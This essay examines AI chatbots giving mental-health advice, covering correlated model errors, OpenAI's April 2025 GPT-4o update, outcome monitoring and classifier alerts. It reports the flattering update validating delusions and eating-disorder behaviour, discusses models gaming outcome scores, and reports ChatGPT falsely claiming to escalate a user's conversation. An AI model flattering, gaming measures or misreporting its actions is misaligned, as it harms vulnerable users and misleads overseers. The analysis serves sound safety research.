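If two counsellors each fail 20% of people, and their failures are independent, both will fail the same 4%. That share rises to 12% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 18% if the correlation is 0.9. Two products that run on the same language model might both fail nearly 20% of people, and their users may not know that the products share a model. Two human counsellors would also both fail more than 4%, because some people are hard for anyone to help.

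*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were unrelated. If two counsellors fail exactly the same 20% of clients, the ratio is 5, because unrelated failures would overlap for only 4% of clients. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. Two mental health apps built on the same model might therefore fail different clients if their developers had changed it enough. But the experiments used programs that classify pictures and text, which are much simpler than chatbots.

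Asking a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in 130 models.

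This kind of likeness is particularly bad for second opinions, because a second counsellor who makes the same mistake as the first seems to confirm it, whereas a different answer would warn the client that one of them must be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave with high consistency, though the comparison covered only 46 questions.

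Part of the similarity comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more likely than others to mislead both people and models. These tests also have correct answers, unlike many questions about a marriage.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that Reddit users had favoured in 1,280 situations with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model sorted the replies into five types, according to how comforting they were and how well they helped the person asking to see the situation realistically and make their own decision. One type, comforting and supportive of the person's judgement, made up between 91% and 99.8% of each model's replies but 46% of the human ones. Using a different model to sort the replies changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Someone who took a problem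 to all three chatbots would probably get three comforting replies, and might take this as a sign that there was nothing to worry about.

Agreement is useful when the shared answer is right. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models from eight companies what they would recommend in 19 invented cases. All 41 recommended CBT for generalised anxiety, a well-supported treatment, so a different recommendation would probably have been worse. Across the disorders, the most often recommended therapy typically appeared in 84% of replies, compared with 60% for the most often recommended drug and 44% for the most often recommended app.

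### Lessons from hiring software

Economists and computer scientists have studied shared algorithms mostly in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse when everyone uses it. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a somewhat more accurate algorithm. Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet under some conditions both would do better if both relied on their own judgement.

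The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate and the second gets the runner-up. If the second firm makes its own ranking, its first choice is often still available, and on average that candidate is better than the second choice on an equally accurate ranking. A slightly more accurate algorithm does not make up for this. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how large the loss could get in a related hiring model and concluded that it was probably not a grave risk.

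The reasoning about second choices applies to clients too, although the result does not carry over directly because clients do not compete for advice. If a chatbot's first suggestion has not helped Paul make his own decisions, he may do better with another counsellor's first suggestion than with the chatbot's second, even if that counsellor is slightly less skilled.

Raghavan later took a more favourable view of shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer the worry that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. They argue that because the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This reply works well for hiring but poorly for counselling, because good advice is not in fixed supply and a client whom the chatbot fails does not free up a place for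 anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the worry would be justified if each firm hired everyone above a fixed standard, and counselling is closer to that case.

They take the loss of varied information more seriously, and suggest combining many algorithms into one. At present, a simple vote among models may not achieve much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it, because models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

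### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case so far of one fault reaching a huge number of users at once is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version praised almost any idea, and users posted examples online. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

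OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. OpenAI scores its models' replies on several measures during training, and for this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

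The update then generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who chatted with the model before launch thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than its experts' unease and launched the update.

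By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, staff removed much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

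A therapist who started flattering every client on a Thursday would have seen perhaps twenty of them by the following Tuesday. An update made ChatGPT flatter its users for the same length of time, and if one user in 50 asked it for personal advice in those days, ten million people got advice from the flattering version. OpenAI wrote that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions, but nobody knows how many users ended a relationship or stopped a treatment because of it. The company also admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said it had a responsibility to adjust with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

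### Choosing and correcting a single counsellor

The same episode shows how quickly a company can correct a single system. OpenAI reduced the flattery for every user in one night. Bisson and colleagues published evidence against debriefing in 1997, and Rose and colleagues recommended ending compulsory sessions in 2002, but each service then had to change its own practice. Therapists who believed in buried memories kept searching for them for years, and no one could correct them all at once.

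However, being able to correct a fault quickly helps only once someone has noticed it. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that users joked about it. If an update had instead made the model slightly too ready to suggest leaving a partner, each user would have seen only their own conversation, and the advice might have seemed reasonable every time. The rollback also did not rid GPT-4o of sycophancy, because it restored a version that OpenAI's staff already had concerns about.

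A single system can also be better than average from the start. Suppose ten chatbots differ in their deterioration rates as much as therapists do. The best of the ten would have a rate of about 2% on average. If all ten million people used it, about 200,000 would get worse, 300,000 fewer than with average therapists. A health service cannot send everyone to its best therapist, who can see only a limited number of people each week.

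A company would first have to find out which of the ten chatbots was best. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% rate of harm from a 5% rate, researchers would need about 1,500 people on each system. No therapist sees that many clients in a few years, but a popular chatbot has that many users within minutes. The choice of measure matters as much as the sample size. A company that relies on users' ratings, as OpenAI partly did with its April update, might pick the most harmful of the ten and give it to everybody.

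Researchers can also test a chatbot in ways that no therapist would accept. Flathers and colleagues sent 855 prompts to each of 41 models, asking every question three times and changing only who seemed to be asking. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to find and remove if one algorithm makes every decision. But test results can soon be out of date. Only five of the 41 models came with a dated version that the developer keeps fixed, and developers can change some of the others without notice.

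Central correction also has a drawback, because it applies to everyone, including people whom the old version suited. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether.

### Models that adapt to each user

A chatbot is perhaps more like millions of counsellors than one, because it gives different people different advice. It will write differently to Leo, the 15-year-old who is nervous about presentations, than to Gerda, who has been in therapy for ten years, and if it has a memory feature, it may adapt further to each of them.

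But clients' outcomes can go wrong together even when the advice they receive is quite different. The flattering version of GPT-4o could give each side of a quarrel a reply that blamed the other. Those replies contradict each other, but both result from the model's flattery, which OpenAI could remove from both conversations with one change. The calculations above depend on whether clients' outcomes go wrong together, not on how the advice is worded.

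Different models also adapt their advice to the user in similar ways. Flathers and colleagues wrote three versions of each case, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and a patient. When asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. The clinician's version named the diagnosis and used medical shorthand, which may account for some of the difference. A patient who consulted several chatbots might never hear of the drug unless she asked about medication. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in advice on giving up smoking. All six models tested mentioned prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, by between 32 and 67 percentage points. There may be good medical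 reasons for that, but if it is a mistake, teenagers would get the same mistake from all six models.

Models may change the details of their advice more readily than their approach. Kumar and colleagues sorted replies into five types and calculated how many each adviser effectively used, from 1 (always the same type) to 5 (all types equally often). The human replies scored 3.9 and the three models between 1.0 and 1.5. Greater variety does not prove that the human replies were better. When the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate the human replies, its replies became as varied, but many were cynical or encouraged people to avoid their problems. Of 178 people with experience of giving advice, most preferred the original model's replies, even when they judged which would help more in the long run.

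Adaptation would make the total harm more predictable if it confined each fault to one group of users. For example, a fault in how a model responds to mania might not affect its advice on insomnia. But the model would have to behave like nine equally busy counsellors with unrelated faults to reduce the spread in the earlier calculation from 3 points to 1.

Some claims about how similar models are have been overstated. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known paper and found that much of the similarity arose because the models were answering the same prompt, though some remained after they allowed for this. They also got more varied replies by changing the prompt. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the smaller model rarely challenged people constructively when it should have, but did so about three times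 as often when its prompt included guidance drawn from a human reply. Ines could therefore get some of the benefit of a second opinion by asking her chatbot to argue that the grey car is a coincidence. But she would first have to doubt her own explanation, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with her makes that less likely.

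## Tracking each client's progress

Therapists are poor at noticing which of their clients are getting worse. If clients fill in a short questionnaire before each session, comparing their scores with the usual progress of similar clients identifies most of those who are deteriorating. This practice, called outcome monitoring, seems to prevent some deterioration in human therapy, although the average effect is small and depends on therapists acting on the results. A chatbot could ask the same questions at almost no cost, but it is less clear who would act on the answers.

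### What therapists miss

For *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan and colleagues asked 40 therapists, half of them trainees, to predict after each session whether the client would finish treatment worse than they started. The therapists knew the study's purpose and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate. Lambert reports in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015) that the therapists predicted deterioration for only 3 of 550 clients, and 40 deteriorated. One of the three predictions was correct, and a trainee made it, so the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse.

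According to Lambert, a statistical rule based on the clients' questionnaires identified 36 of the 40. (The original abstract gives 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session.) The comparison was a little unfair to the therapists because they had to answer yes or no, and a therapist who thought a client had a 30% risk of deteriorating would sensibly answer no. Someone who answered no for all 550 clients would have been right 93% of the time. These figures also leave out how many clients the rule flagged who did not get worse.

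Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined whether therapists noticed worsening that had already happened. At an American university counselling centre, they found 70 sessions in which the client's questionnaire score was well above (worse than) its starting level, and read the therapist's notes. Only 15 of the notes (21%) mentioned any worsening. Even when the score had risen since the previous session by at least twice the usual threshold for a real change, only 13 of 41 notes (32%) mentioned it. Therapists may have noticed more than they wrote down, but they were responsible for scoring the questionnaires, often after the session, so most of them had the score and apparently gave it little weight.

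Therapists' high opinion of their own work may be part of the reason. In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) asked 129 professionals in private practice to compare their skills with those of similarly qualified colleagues. On average they placed themselves at the 80th percentile, and nobody placed themselves below the 50th. Nearly half said that none of their clients got worse. Only 26% of the people contacted replied, and modest therapists may have been less willing to do so.

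The therapists estimated, on average, that 3.7% of clients got worse, not far from the 5% found in trials of therapy for depression, though a study of 6,000 clients in routine care found 8%. As a group, therapists have a fair idea of how often clients deteriorate, but they often fail to recognise when a particular client is deteriorating. Lambert points out that clients make this harder by hiding their negative reactions during sessions. A therapist with a full caseload also has to remember how each client seemed a month or two ago.

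### The questionnaire, the curve and the alert

Michael Lambert, an American psychologist, began developing his method in 1992 after advising a health care company that wanted its case managers to concentrate on clients who were not improving. It has four steps:

1. Before each session, the client answers 45 questions about the past week, which takes about five minutes. They cover symptoms, relationships and how well the client is managing at work, at home or in their studies.
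2. Software compares the score with an expected recovery curve, which shows how earlier clients with the same starting score progressed on average.
3. If the client is doing much worse than the curve predicts, the software alerts the therapist.
4. The client then answers 40 more questions about possible causes: the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from other people, and recent events. The therapist sees which answers suggest a problem, along with a decision tree and a list of things to try.

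"Much worse" means outside a tolerance band around the curve. In one English version, the band contains 80% of comparable clients, so about one in ten will be above its upper edge at any session.

Ines, the client with nightmares after a car crash, starts therapy with a score of 14. The table shows her first five sessions, with an invented curve for clients who start at 14.

| Session | Ines's score | Expected score | Upper edge of the band | Alert |
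|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | – | – |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 17 | No |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 16 | No |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 16 | No |
| 5 | 17 | 10 | 15 | Yes |

Ines's score of 17 triggers an alert because most people who started with the same score as her have improved by now. A system that sent alerts only about clients who had already deteriorated would not send one until her score reached 20.

Ines's therapist could easily dismiss the alert, because Ines described the crash in detail for the first time in the fourth session and a few bad nights are normal after that. But Ines's answers to the extra questions show that she trusts her therapist and has nobody else to talk to. When the therapist asks about this, Ines says that her sister, who was driving, has stopped answering her calls, which the therapist had not known. The therapist continues the trauma work, spends part of the next session on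 the sister, discusses the case with her supervisor and checks a week later whether the score has fallen.

Lambert describes a real case of this kind. A student who was about to get married kept asking her therapist's opinion on wedding dresses, and he thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alert, her answers to the extra questions showed that she lacked support. Her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. The therapist suggested a joint session with them.

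The extra questions may not be equally useful. In *Why do patients go off track?*, suicidal thoughts, low motivation and stressful events predicted that a patient would soon be doing worse than expected, but a poor relationship with the therapist and a lack of social support did not.

### Does monitoring prevent deterioration?

The most impressive results come largely from Lambert's own research group. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* (Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues, 2018) reports that among clients who had gone off track, the deterioration rate fell from 23.2% to 15.2% when therapists received alerts, and to 8.5% when they also had the problem-solving tools. Lambert, a co-author of that paper, elsewhere gives rates of 20.1% without monitoring and 5.5% with alerts and tools, from a pooled analysis of six studies.

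Five of those six studies took place at the same university counselling centre, and only four assigned clients at random. Two of the studies that tested the tools had no unmonitored group of their own and used records of earlier clients for comparison. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the system. The figures could still be correct, but they probably show the method at its best.

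*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested monitoring in ordinary English health services. The trial randomly assigned 77 therapists to work with or without alerts as they treated 2,233 patients. All the therapists already had charts of their patients' scores, so the trial tested only the added effect of the expected curve, the alert and a day of training. Averaged over all patients, alerts made no significant difference to symptoms. Among patients who went off track, 6.5% deteriorated if their therapist received alerts, compared with 11.1% if not, and the patients in the alert group finished with slightly milder depression and anxiety.

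The trial also shows how many false alarms to expect. The researchers also worked out which patients were off track in the group without alerts. These included 68 of the 76 who deteriorated, but also 542 who did not. In both groups, 57.7% of patients went off track. A typical patient filled in two questionnaires at each of six sessions, and so had many chances to score among the worst tenth at least once. An alert is therefore a reason to look more closely at a client, though the client will most likely be fine. On these figures, therapists would need to receive alerts for 21 or 22 patients to prevent one deterioration.

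The therapists had volunteered, and nobody checked whether they discussed the alerts with patients and supervisors as they had been trained to do. The researchers did not follow patients after treatment ended, so we don't know whether the benefit lasted.

A wider survey of the research, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), is less encouraging. It pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Monitoring improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 among clients who were off track. In the 26 studies that reported deterioration, 4.6% of clients got worse with monitoring and 5.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer clients dropped out with monitoring (20.9% compared with 24.5%).

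In an earlier Cochrane review, Kendrick and colleagues (2016) found no effect on clients as a whole and rated the quality of the research as generally low. But their estimate for clients who were off track was 0.22, slightly higher than that of de Jong and colleagues. The reviews differ mainly on whether monitoring helps clients who are already improving, and there is little reason to expect that it would.

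Recent work has not changed this picture much. In *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes*, de Jong, Douglas and Wolpert (2025) count ten meta-analyses with small to medium effects and note that therapists still underuse the method in routine care. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* analyses six trials with 131 therapists. If the finding in its title is right, monitoring may help most when the therapist is less effective.

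### An alert that nobody acts on

How much a questionnaire helps depends on what the therapist does with the results. Among off-track clients, de Jong and colleagues found an effect of 0.04 when therapists saw only raw scores, 0.12 when they also saw an expected curve, and 0.36 when they had problem-solving tools as well. The last figure rests on six studies, some of them from Lambert's group. The general pattern makes sense, though, because therapists who see only raw scores have to notice the problem themselves, and even after an alert they still have to work out its cause.

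Many therapists do not look at the reports on their clients' progress. In one Dutch trial, only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and monitoring helped only the clients of that half. Those therapists may have been more conscientious in other ways, so the reports may not explain all of the benefit. An American trial at two clinics did not get monitoring properly started at one of them, and found no effect there.

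Therapists who do notice a problem may still continue treatment unchanged. Of the 21 notes in Hatfield and colleagues' main sample that recorded worsening or at least the score, five recorded a decision to continue as before and seven recorded no decision. In a separate survey of 36 therapists, a third said they would respond to deterioration by offering more frequent sessions, but none of the 21 notes recorded a decision to do so.

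Some reluctance to track progress is understandable. Rozental and colleagues warn that therapists may feel threatened if managers can use the scores to compare them, and that severely ill patients might then be referred elsewhere. A company that published its chatbot's deterioration rate would have the same reason to turn away the users most likely to raise it.

### Monitoring a chatbot's users

Therapists hear every word of a session and still miss most deterioration, so a chatbot may still need questionnaires even though it receives every message a user writes. A language model may do better than therapists, since it can compare today's messages with those from three months ago. Developers could check this with a fairer version of Hannan and colleagues' test. They would have the model rank users by their risk of getting worse, then compare the ranking with the users' own questionnaires.

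The thumbs-up ratings that companies already collect are no substitute for tracking each client's progress, because a client can be satisfied with therapy while getting worse. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues, 2019) describes a 60-year-old man whose scores on two questionnaires were reliably worse after 30 sessions of CBT. He was highly satisfied with the therapy and believed he had got worse because it was ending.

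Digital mental health products have a poor record of tracking clients' progress. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of apps, online courses and similar treatments, and found that eight had collected no safety data. It found no evidence of continuing safety review for any of the six products that were open to the public. The review's search dates from June 2022, so it does not cover today's chatbots. Even in the Therabot trial, where staff reviewed every reply, the first follow-up scores came after four weeks, too late to alert staff during the period of daily prompts.

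Suppose that Nadia, who talks to a chatbot every night and has stopped calling her friends, agrees to proper monitoring. Once a week, on a page separate from the chat, she answers a few questions about her mood, sleep, work and time with other people over the past seven days. Asking her at every conversation would be too often, since she might open the chatbot five times in an evening. Låver and colleagues recommend measuring how people function in daily life because their patients described a depletion that symptom scores miss. These questions would still miss some problems. Paul's mood recovered while he was becoming dependent on his therapist, and no symptom questionnaire measures whether a client has taken on the counsellor's values.

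The expected curve would have to come from other chatbot users, who are on average less ill than therapy clients and come and go as they please. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* explains that the usual statistical method works with scores from uneven intervals, so the irregular timing is manageable. A more serious problem is that the curve shows only what normally happens to people who use the chatbot. If the chatbot made everyone slightly worse, the curve would include that harm, and Nadia would look normal. Detecting the harm requires monitoring all users and comparing them with people who do not use the chatbot.

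In the trials of human therapy, an alert normally went to a therapist who knew the client and would see them again. A company with a mental health product could send alerts to a clinician on its staff, who would read Nadia's recent conversations with her permission, ring her and, if necessary, help her find a therapist. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots usually have no such clinician. They could show Nadia her own curve, have the chatbot ask her the extra questions about causes, or contact a friend she had named in advance. Leaving the response entirely to the chatbot would be unwise, because its replies may be making her worse.

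Finding enough staff would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible. If a million users were monitored for six weeks as the English patients were, about 577,000 of them would go off track at least once. One 15-minute call to each would take about 144,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 700 people for those six weeks. If the calls helped as much as the English therapists did after an alert, about 27,000 fewer people would deteriorate. That is optimistic, because the therapists could change the treatment over several sessions, while a caller would have only 15 minutes. Calling only users who stay outside the band for two weeks in a row would save a lot of staff time, but some users would wait longer for help.

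### Missing answers

Outcome monitoring works only for people who fill in the questionnaire, and those who are doing badly may be the first to stop. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are getting worse, and that 40% of them respond, compared with 80% of the rest. The measured rate of deterioration would be 5.3%, when the true rate is 10%. The 60 deteriorating users who don't respond could never trigger an alert, which matters more to users than the inaccurate rate.

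Missing scores were a minor problem in the English trial. About a quarter of patients dropped out, but the researchers lacked a final score for only 4.4% because patients had filled in the questionnaires before every session. An appointment with a therapist also gives people a reason to finish the form, and a missed appointment is a warning. Seven of the 36 therapists surveyed by Hatfield and colleagues listed it among the signs of deterioration. When a chatbot user stops answering, the company cannot tell whether she is in despair, has recovered, or is bored with the form. It can at least message her after two missed weeks and let her reply with one tap instead of a full questionnaire.

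### Training a model on the score

A company that measures outcomes will be tempted to train its model to improve them. Outcome scores seem a better target than the thumbs-up ratings that helped to produce the flattering version of GPT-4o, but a model can still raise them without helping anyone. It might learn to be especially soothing on the day of the questionnaire, to remind users how far they have come just before they answer, or to encourage them to see their problems as smaller than they are. Nobody would have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour is followed by better scores.

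De Jong and colleagues found that monitoring clients of human therapists had an effect of 0.19 when judged by the same questionnaire the therapists were watching, but 0.08 when judged by a separate one. Therapists may have steered towards the score, clients may have learned to give encouraging answers, or the monitored questionnaires may simply be more sensitive to change. The gap could be much wider with a model trained on millions of scores.

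The obvious precaution is to keep the monitoring scores out of training. A company that does train on them should judge the result by a measure the model has had no chance to influence, such as a different questionnaire or interviews with a random sample of users by people outside the company. If the weekly scores improve but the interviews show no improvement, the model has probably learned to improve the scores without helping users.

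### Can mood tracking make people feel worse?

Regular questions about mood may remind people of an illness they would rather forget, or show them that they are getting worse when they feel unable to do anything about it. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, reviewed 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder recorded their mood at least weekly for three months or more. They pooled the studies that reported such problems and found that mood worsened in about 2% of participants and that tracking added to stress or felt like a burden for about 4%.

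The true figures could be much higher or lower. Only 15 of the 77 studies reported adverse events, and they counted only people who left, which misses anyone who felt worse and carried on. On the other hand, people with depression or bipolar disorder often get worse without tracking anything, and the reviewers could not tell which cases the tracking had caused. The English trial of alerts does not show how often tracking makes people worse either, because patients in both groups filled in the same questionnaires.

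Delgadillo and colleagues also mention a study in which monitoring may have led to worse results for some patients with personality disorders who were already off track. Their therapists received the scores too, so any harm could have come from the questions, the scores or the therapists' reactions.

A 2% risk would be acceptable for someone like Ines if someone reads her answers and helps her when she needs it. It is harder to justify if nobody reads them. The risk may also not be worth taking for Leo, the 15-year-old who began to notice his heart racing after he read about social anxiety. He has little to gain from monitoring, and a weekly question about his anxiety would give him another reason to look for it.

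## Detecting harm across millions of users

Weekly questionnaires can identify a user who is doing worse than expected, but finding out whether a chatbot has raised the number of people who get worse requires comparing tens of thousands of people who used it, or a new version of it, with similar people who did not. AI companies have enough users to do this within days. So far, the best-known figures on distress among users are OpenAI's counts of what people type into ChatGPT, which reveal little about how ChatGPT affects them.

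### How many people a comparison needs

If 5.0% of people deteriorate with the old version of a chatbot and 5.5% with the new one, the number of people required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 is the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.050 and 0.055, n is about 31,000. The Therabot trial had about 100 people in each group, and even MYRIAD, the trial of mindfulness lessons in British schools, had about 4,000.

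If the share of people who get worse rises by half a percentage point, that means 50,000 more people among ten million users. In a therapist's caseload of 75, the same rise amounts to less than half a client, so nobody at the clinic would notice.

Detecting rarer harms requires far larger groups. If one user in 10,000 has a psychiatric emergency during a study, and an update raises that risk by a fifth, researchers need about 4.3 million people in each group to detect the increase.

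A large sample reduces random error but not bias. If 6% of five million heavy users of a chatbot deteriorated, compared with 5% of five million light users, chance would not explain the difference. But the entire difference could still arise because people who were already getting worse used the chatbot more.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

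| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

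To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched. The company called this an initial analysis. It warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

Newer percentages are hard to find. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. If the old rate still held, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, but the rate may well have changed along with the model and its users.

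None of these figures measures harm from ChatGPT. Many people who type about suicide would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot. The figures count them the same way whether the conversation made them safer or put them in more danger. The total could rise because people have come to trust the chatbot with their worst thoughts, or fall because they have learned that mentioning suicide brings up a helpline number and have stopped mentioning it. It also leaves out users who are becoming depressed but ask only for recipes.

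The weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, to almost 8%, if they are different people each week.

The figure for emotional attachment is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI looked for signs that someone was attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Nadia, who talks to a chatbot every night, might match that description, but her messages may not show whether she gave up her friends for the chatbot or had already lost them.

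OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these three areas by 65% to 80% from the August 2025 version. The improvement is probably real, since clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found 39% to 52% fewer bad replies. But OpenAI measured replies against its own guides and did not track how users fared. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, whereas two people choosing at random between two ratings would agree on half.

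### When most alerts are wrong

A company that can estimate how many users are at risk might try to find and help them. But people at risk are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who are fine.

Take one million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. Give the classifier a sensitivity of 90%, which means it flags 90% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, which means it correctly leaves alone 99% of the rest. It flags 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. The share of correct alerts is

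1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

A company can make the classifier stricter, at the price of missing more people. The table compares three invented settings.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct alerts per million users | False alerts | Share correct | People at risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| 60% and 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 600 |
| 40% and 99.99% | 600 | 100 | 86% | 900 |

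OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but gives no error rates for its own system, which also affect its published estimates. A classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody was at risk, well above the published 0.15%, so OpenAI must have used a more accurate classifier or corrected for the errors. If the 0.15% were an uncorrected count from a classifier with 90% sensitivity, the true share of users at risk would be about 0.16% with a specificity of 99.99%, but only 0.06% with 99.9%.

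Applied to 800 million weekly users, the first setting in the table would produce about nine million alerts a week. If a person spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. The strictest setting would need about 1,200 reviewers but would miss 720,000 people at risk every week.

OpenAI's actual team seems to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of messages and cannot keep up. One reviewer, Sarah, felt as if her job was reading people's diaries. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the delay, but they would read more private conversations. At a precision of 12%, about seven in eight of those conversations would belong to people who were not at risk.

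A second classifier could check the alerts first. If it had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors were independent of the original classifier's, the share of correct alerts would rise from 12% to 55%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both classifiers would often wrongly flag the same joke or line from a novel.

More context may also help. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI describes recognising such risk as a difficult, long-term challenge. The summaries have so far concentrated on self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out dependence and most delusions.

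Even an accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in 2025 believing that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation for review, which gave him reason to think that someone at the company knew.

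Companies can also alert relatives, who know the person and can act at once. But a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found that ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers did not reliably alert parents.

### Randomised updates

A company could test whether a change to a chatbot harms people by giving the new version to most users and making a randomly chosen group wait two weeks. Because the choice is random, people who were already getting worse will be equally common in both groups. If OpenAI had withheld the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 from 1% of its users, about five million people, it could have detected a rise in the share showing suicidal intent from 0.150% to 0.155%.

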